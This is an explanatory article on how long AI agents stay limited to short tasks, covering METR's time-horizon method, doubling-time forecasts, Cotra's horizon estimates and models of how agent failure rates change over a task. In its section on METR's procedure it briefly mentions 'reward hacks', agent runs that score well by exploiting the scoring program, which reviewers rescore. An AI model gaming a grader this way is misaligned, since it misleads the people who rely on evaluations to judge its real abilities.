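# Whether AI limited to short tasks is a lasting condition or a brief phase

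## What does “short-horizon-only” mean, and what would count as lasting?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps, without a person guiding each one. In late 2026, agents finish many tasks that would take a skilled person a few hours, but far fewer projects that would take weeks or months. Such AI is "short-horizon-only", meaning that people can rely on it for tasks of up to about a working day but not much longer. Forecasters disagree about how long this condition will last, which matters to anyone choosing a career, drafting a law or building a business around what AI cannot yet do.

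Adding a feature that lets friends split a restaurant bill to a payments app involves tasks of very different lengths.

- Minutes: write the function that divides the total, and a test for it.
- Hours: fit the function into the existing payment code, and find out why an old test now fails.
- Weeks: change how the company stores payments without losing any records, agree the change with the teams that depend on them, and release it to a few customers at a time.
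- Months: decide that the feature was worth building, watch whether anyone uses it, and fix or scrap it accordingly.

Agents routinely do the minutes-long pieces. They do better on hours-long pieces in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, than in work inside a company. On the benchmark used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. For company work, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, but researchers had also changed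 what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Success also varies with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

In projects that take weeks or months, agents do parts of the work and a person coordinates the whole. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

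An agent that is good at hour-long tasks may not be able to do a longer job, even if someone splits the job into small enough pieces. Each piece depends on things that somebody learned while doing the others, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which piece was at fault. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that if splitting always worked, an AI that could do every one-second task could automate the entire economy, which seems absurd.

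### Three things called a horizon

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for three different quantities, and often slide between them.

The most common measure of task length is human time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon is a measure of difficulty. The expert is new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire, so someone who already knows it might need less time. The task must also be a single connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

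Another quantity is the delay before feedback arrives, which Ajeya Cotra called the effective horizon length in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defined it, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to show with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, each being the amount of processing that corresponds to a second of human activity. On that scale, the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) used to train the language model GPT-3 come to about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

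Feedback delay still affects how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

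The last measure is running time, or how long an agent works unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a long time can take an agent much less. Running time also adds up across copies. In October, OpenAI's researchers each averaged 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per day, and more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. The Rundown AI notes that these figures measure activity and are little guide to the quality of the output.

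The three measures can differ widely for a single task, as the payments app shows. Suppose a developer would need four hours to redesign the payment page (the human time), an agent does it in forty minutes (the running time), and the company then waits six weeks to learn whether fewer customers abandon their purchases (the feedback delay). Now suppose another agent watches the company's servers from Friday evening to Monday morning. It runs for more than two days, but each check would take a person a minute and the checks hardly depend on one another, so the long run isn't evidence that the agent can do two-day tasks.

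Training with a short feedback delay can also produce skill at longer tasks. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota became strong with an effective horizon of only about two minutes, although a typical game takes about 20. Cotra attributed this largely to fast combat tactics that made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. So even if companies can only afford to train on problems with quick feedback, their models may still be able to do longer tasks.

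### Where the question came from

Cotra wanted to know when anyone could afford to train "transformative" AI, by which she meant AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She estimated how many computing operations this would take, using the human brain, the genome and evolution as rough guides. In her main hypotheses, the number of operations rises in direct proportion to the effective horizon length. She called that length her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one subjective second to several subjective years seemed plausible to her. She therefore split the range into three parts and gave each its own probability.

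| Effective horizon | Range in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 15% |

(Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours. This looks like a slip, since each of her three ranges spans a factor of 1,000, and the long range's one-year median fits only if it starts at 1.7 weeks.) The remaining 35% went to hypotheses that do not use these ranges, including 10% for the possibility that training would require more compute than any of her estimates.

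The separate weights allow for AI that is competent only at short tasks. If the short hypothesis holds, training on problems with quick feedback is enough to transform the economy, so there is little or no period when AI is limited to short tasks. If the medium or long one holds, companies can afford capable short-horizon models well before they can afford longer-horizon ones. Cotra expected the short-horizon models to be useful in the meantime, and guessed that they could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable labour that people did in 2020, such as customer service, routine coding, scheduling and repetitive factory work.

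She argued for long horizons on the grounds that an AI that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations of months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two models learns better. She also gave reasons why the true horizon could be much shorter. Human ratings can stand in for distant results, much as parents reward children for homework that benefits them years later. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some skills, such as arithmetic, carry over from small problems to large ones.

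In 2020 "short" meant feedback within 17 minutes, but it now usually means a task that takes a person up to a day. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a look back at the forecast, credits Cotra with bringing "time horizons" into common use, but the AI Futures Project traces its own version more closely to the researcher Richard Ngo, who classed AI systems by how long a knowledgeable person would need to match them. Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, but in November 2026 Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present speed-up of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

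### Three claims that "stable" can make

Someone who calls the short-horizon period stable may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

One claim is that abilities reach a lasting plateau, where the time horizon stops or nearly stops growing before it reaches week-long or month-long tasks. Benchmarks can test this directly.

The short-horizon-only condition could also last if abilities keep growing on benchmarks but not in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes close to this position. He compared the horizons implied by benchmark trends with those OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A gap that stays at a constant ratio only causes delay. If the real-work horizon were always one thirty-third of the benchmark figure,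 it would reach today's benchmark level after about five more doublings and keep growing. For the condition to last, the ratio has to keep widening about as fast as the benchmark figure grows. Naam does argue that it is widening, but his comparison for OpenAI covers only June to October, which is weak evidence for a claim about a decade.

The third claim is that the economy settles around AI that does short tasks and people who do the rest, with firms, wages, schools and regulation adapted to that division for ten years or more. This could happen even while AI's abilities grow, if firms adopt it slowly or the law requires a person to be in charge. It might not happen even if those abilities plateau, because firms could spend the whole decade reorganising around them. A settled economy need not have mass unemployment. Cotra pointed out that automating a given share of tasks usually removes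 a much smaller share of employment, since new technology creates new work.

### When would the period be over?

A claim about how long the short-horizon period will last needs an observable end point, defined by a task length, a success rate and a setting.

A common choice of task length is one month, or about 167 working hours. According to the AI Futures Project, METR adopted it for two reasons. First, Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people at tasks they are given a month to do would necessarily surpass them at writing large software applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. Second, a month is around when a new employee has settled in and starts to be worth the salary, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn its way around a company as a person does. The stricter alternative is a year of work, about 2,000 hours.

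A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Epoch AI observed that on METR's early-2025 curve, doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds needed, so it cuts the horizon to about a quarter. Raising it from 50% to 99% cuts the horizon to about a hundredth. If that rule still holds, a model that succeeds half the time at 27 hours manages 80% at about 7 hours and 99% at about 16 minutes. The 99% figure is shaky. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

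The horizon depends on the setting, and is shorter for real work and longer for tasks whose results are easy to check. For large software tasks where a computer can easily verify the result, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at around 20 times the figure on METR's suite.

The table shows how many times the horizon would have to double to reach each end point. The counts start from the 27-hour figure for benchmarks and OpenAI's October results for real work. Where the success rate is above 50%, they use Epoch AI's rule.

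| End point | Where AI stood in late 2026 | Doublings still needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50%, benchmark | up to 27 hours | between 2 and 3 |
| One month, 80%, benchmark | about 7 hours | between 4 and 5 |
| One year, 50%, benchmark | up to 27 hours | about 6 |
| One month, 50%, real work at an AI company | about 2 to 4 hours | about 6 |
| One month, 99%, benchmark | about 16 minutes | about 9 |
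| One month, 80%, most occupations | no measurement | unknown |

The answer can therefore depend on the end point chosen. The same pace of growth could end the period soon by the first row but leave it running for years by the fifth, and requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% delays the end more than requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones. Some people choose a row because of what might follow from reaching it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* uses month-long tasks at an 80% success rate because automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially. Others name a milestone without a success rate. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents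 were still failing at most four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both statements can be true because "able to" doesn't specify how often the agents succeed.

Even specialists who agree on the milestone disagree about the time horizon it requires. When the AI Futures Project asked what horizon an AI would need to match the best human programmers, one forecaster's 80% range ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, while another's extended to 1,200 years. The second forecaster doubted that benchmark hours convert into real ones, and thought an AI might need an enormous horizon on METR's tasks to do a few months of real work. The last row of the table is even harder to estimate, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

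## How is task length measured, and how fast has it grown?

Nearly all the benchmark horizons people quote come from a single procedure that METR published in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and worked out how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR has since changed the set of tasks twice, and its estimate of how fast horizons are growing changed each time.

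### Timing people and running agents

The paper used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). Longer ones include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules (56 minutes). One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without breaking it. A program scores every attempt, so each task needs a right answer or a numerical target.

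METR paid professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. This keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Failed attempts don't count, although people failed nearly half the time on tasks longer than a minute. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

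Task length also depends heavily on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on some fixes from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Someone who works on that code every day might therefore finish a "four-hour task" in 13 to 48 minutes.

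Each agent then attempts each task about eight times in the original paper's procedure and six times in METR's current one. METR scores every result as a pass or a fail. For tasks graded on a scale, it sets the pass mark at roughly what a person achieves. Reviewers also look for and rescore "reward hacks", runs in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

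### Finding the 50% point

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1, a 50% chance. The fitting program finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. The curve is fitted against the logarithm of human time, so only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters. Going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

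*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula becomes 4 = (137 ÷ 25)^β, and β is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is a bit less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter.

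An agent's 50% time horizon mainly reflects which tasks it can do at all, so running it again on the same task helps less than the percentage suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt had been an independent draw from METR's curve.

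### The series since 2019

METR measures growth by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and drawing a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. According to the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up.

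The table shows how the horizon has grown. The 95% intervals reflect how much an estimate would vary with a different sample of tasks and runs.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
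| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | not given |

GPT-5 has a horizon of 3.6 hours here, not 2 hours 17 minutes, because METR changed the tasks. The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 use Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and it more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. (The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which affected its measurements.)

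The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. These changes made the growth trend steeper, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to the new tasks' slightly different range of difficulty, which means it is measuring a slightly different trend. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

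| Estimate | Period | Doubling time in months | 95% interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with older figures for the earliest models | 2019 to 2025 | 6.5 | not given |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 2.9 | not given |
| Kinniment and colleagues | report of November 2026 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 4.9 |

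Even the enlarged set soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated. The set then had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find where an agent's curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 failed too few to locate that point precisely, so its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

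Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design.

METR added harder tasks for its report of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, some would take people far longer than anything in the original set, others are more open-ended, and models do worse where judgment matters. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the original seven-month trend. The interval is wide, ranging from about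 fivefold to fiftyfold growth a year.

Growth has almost certainly been faster since 2024 than before. If o3's 110-minute horizon had kept growing at the original rate, the best models would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026. They reached twice that, and on harder tasks. The change of tasks can't explain the whole difference, because within Time Horizon 1.1 alone the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

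The pace during 2026 is harder to measure because the last two rows of the table of models use different tasks, and Opus 4.6's true figure could have been far from 12 hours. Taken at face value, those rows show only a little over one doubling between February and November, which would be a sharp slowdown. In January Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by March thought this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but nobody knows what the same models would have scored if the old tasks had been long enough to measure them.

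### From a doubling time to a date

Anyone can turn a doubling time into a forecast with one formula:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)

The log₂ term is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. If the current horizon is 27 hours and the target is 200 hours, somewhat more than a working month, the ratio is 7.4, or about 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 10.4 months, so the horizon would reach 200 hours in early October 2027, counting from the date of METR's report.

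Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation gives July 2027. A different starting point probably explains the difference. METR dates each horizon by the model's release, and counting from early September 2026 gives July. METR's fitted line could also be somewhat above 27 hours by late November.

The doubling time matters more as the target gets further away. The table gives the months needed to reach each target from 27 hours, using METR's central estimate of the doubling time, both ends of its interval, and the original seven-month trend.

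| Target | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.5 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 18.4 |
| 200 hours | 6.1 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 20.2 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 13.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 | 43.5 |

These figures are for a 50% success rate. Requiring 80% adds about 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the central estimate.

This assumes that the horizon keeps growing exponentially, the pattern that has fitted METR's data best so far. The estimated pace can also change quickly. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while the central estimate from November 2026 is September 2027.

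### Do the numbers survive reanalysis?

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues explained in the original paper. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together. That moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested this by reanalysing METR's data. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or on someone's guess. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. A consistent error as large as the variation in how fast people work would raise or lower every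 horizon by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it shifts a forecast by a little over four months in either direction, which is tolerable for a forecast measured in years. ErnestScribbler also pointed out a possible bias that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. This error would grow with task length, so it could change the estimated doubling time as well as the estimated task lengths.

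Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found it close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

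Their curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's method on all twelve of their scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their horizon estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates. The flat stretch casts some doubt on growth rates measured from 2023 or 2024, when the best models' horizons were still within it, but it can't account for the fast growth from one hour to five during 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

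Their result matters more for forecasting future horizons. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond about 30 hours, where METR's older tasks end. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length, a modest improvement in the models could make the horizon jump from days to months. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian suggest also looking at a model's estimated ability without converting it into hours. So far this makes little difference, because their ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's horizons, but the two could diverge on much longer tasks.

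Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to tasks that METR didn't design, using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. This confirms the exponential growth but probably overstates its speed. The human times were estimates of how long an experienced maintainer would need, and they may be too low for the easy tasks. If so, they understate the horizons of weaker models, which can do few of the harder tasks, and make the growth look faster than it was.

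### Horizons outside software

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A much shorter horizon doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. If horizons in some field were a hundredth as long as in software but doubled just as fast, the field would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

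However, it isn't clear that other fields have kept up with the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no similar speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models, so it could easily have missed one.

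In some fields the time horizon may not be a useful measure, because the method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. One likely reason is that a question about an hour-long film takes a person an hour mainly because they have to watch the film. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that is true of most jobs, an employer can't use a time horizon to work out which tasks an AI will manage.

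## What makes long tasks harder for AI than short ones?

On METR's software tasks, at least, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. One possible reason is that a long task is a series of short ones, each with a small chance of failure. If so, making each step more reliable also lengthens the tasks an agent can finish, and there is no special barrier at a week or a month. But long tasks may also need abilities that short ones don't, such as learning from last week's mistakes. Models could then keep improving at day-long tasks without ever managing a month-long one, and the limit to short tasks could last.

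### When small risks add up

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the first idea into a formula. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. Success then falls off the way a radioactive substance decays:

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

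Here S(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is its 50% time horizon, which works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also shows what higher reliability costs. To find the 80% horizon, set S(*t*) to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

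*t* = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32*h*

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at 0.0145*h*, or 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about a tenth of that.

An agent's hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. In Ord's model, halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, which would explain why METR found the 50% and 80% horizons growing at almost the same pace. Agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about six doublings after they reach 50%. Ord put that delay at about four years, using METR's estimate at the time of seven months per doubling. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be 22 months.

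This model sets no fixed limit on the length of task an agent can finish. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours has a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour, and cutting that to 0.4% would give it a half-life of one working month. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for steps instead of hours. An AI model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the second would look barely better than the first. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to be slowing while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

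### The measured curve has a different shape

The half-life model predicts too much success on short tasks. GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out, allows for this by adding a shape parameter, *k*:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises. GPT-5's two measured horizons give a *k* of about 0.67, but this doesn't test the curve because two adjustable parameters can always match two measurements.

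The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the 50% point. The table shows three curves for GPT-5. All three put its success rate at 50% for 137-minute tasks, and the last two also put it at 80% for 25-minute tasks.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task | Success on a one-month task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2 minutes | 9% | practically zero |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.67 | 14 seconds | 20% | about 1 in 200,000 |
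| METR's logistic curve | 29 seconds | 26% | 3% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the hazard rate stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data and finding *k* below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Most models had a *k* of around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but *k* changed little, so the rate fell no faster.

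If that is right, people have an advantage on long tasks that a 50% horizon doesn't show. If a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, then with Hamilton's shapes the person succeeds at a task eight times that long 22% of the time, and the agent 9%. On a task an eighth as long as the horizon, the agent does better, with 82% to the person's 73%. One explanation is that people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. But METR's human curve pools people of different ability, and Ord warned in 2025 that pooling alone can flatten a curve in this way.

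Hamilton's fits don't settle which curve to use, either. METR's logistic curve fit the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which matters because much useful work needs that level of reliability. In the table, where the curves share two points, the gap is only twofold. Still, reaching 99% takes about nine doublings from the 50% horizon on the Weibull curve and six on the half-life curve, which is a difference of nearly a year at the current pace.

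### What repeated runs reveal

The pooling problem applies to tasks as well as people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard rate falls within a task or some tasks are easier than others.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the constant hazard rate implied by that figure, the agent would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, because it still completes most of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the overall percentages might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

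Running each task twice can separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long, because both require the same number of minutes without a failure. This holds even when easy and hard tasks are mixed. In the example, the agent succeeds in both runs on 25% of eight-hour tasks and in a single run on 25% of 16-hour tasks. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the second half of a longer task adds less risk than the first, so a task must be more than twice as long for its single-run success rate to match the shorter task's two-run rate. If the hazard rate rises, the matching task is less than twice as long.

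When Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the strongest models, the evidence leaned toward a rising one. In the newer set of tasks, requiring two successes instead of one typically had the same effect as making the task about 1.4 times as long. Zhao also cites a separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon for succeeding once is about 2.3 times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times out of four. A constant hazard rate would make it four times as long.

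The evidence for a rising hazard rate is fragile, though. On the newer tasks, nine of the ten strongest models showed clear evidence of a rising rate, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that repeated runs of a task don't share a hidden cause of failure, such as a fault in the computers that ran them, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones.

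Even if the result is sound, it has two possible explanations. Agents might make more mistakes as they go along, perhaps because earlier errors mislead them. Or longer tasks might contain harder problems, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as difficult as a two-hour one. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because no task appears at more than one length.

The second reading fits a comparison that the computer scientist Boaz Barak draws in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, crediting Jacob Hilton. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A task's length could work like a rating, with the model as the opponent. On this view, a model fails a long task because the task is beyond its skill, not because it was unlucky along the way. This would explain why, as Nguyen and Fithian found, repeated attempts at a task usually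 all succeed or all fail.

Neither reading gives much reason to expect a plateau, because horizons kept doubling throughout the period these data cover, whether or not the hazard rate changed during each task.

### The same task, made longer

A controlled experiment can test a model on one task at many lengths, which isn't possible with METR's data. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

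Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones. Accuracy on each individual turn also fell as the task went on, so the hazard rate rose in this experiment.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made next. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Very large models remained almost perfectly accurate after a long history without errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

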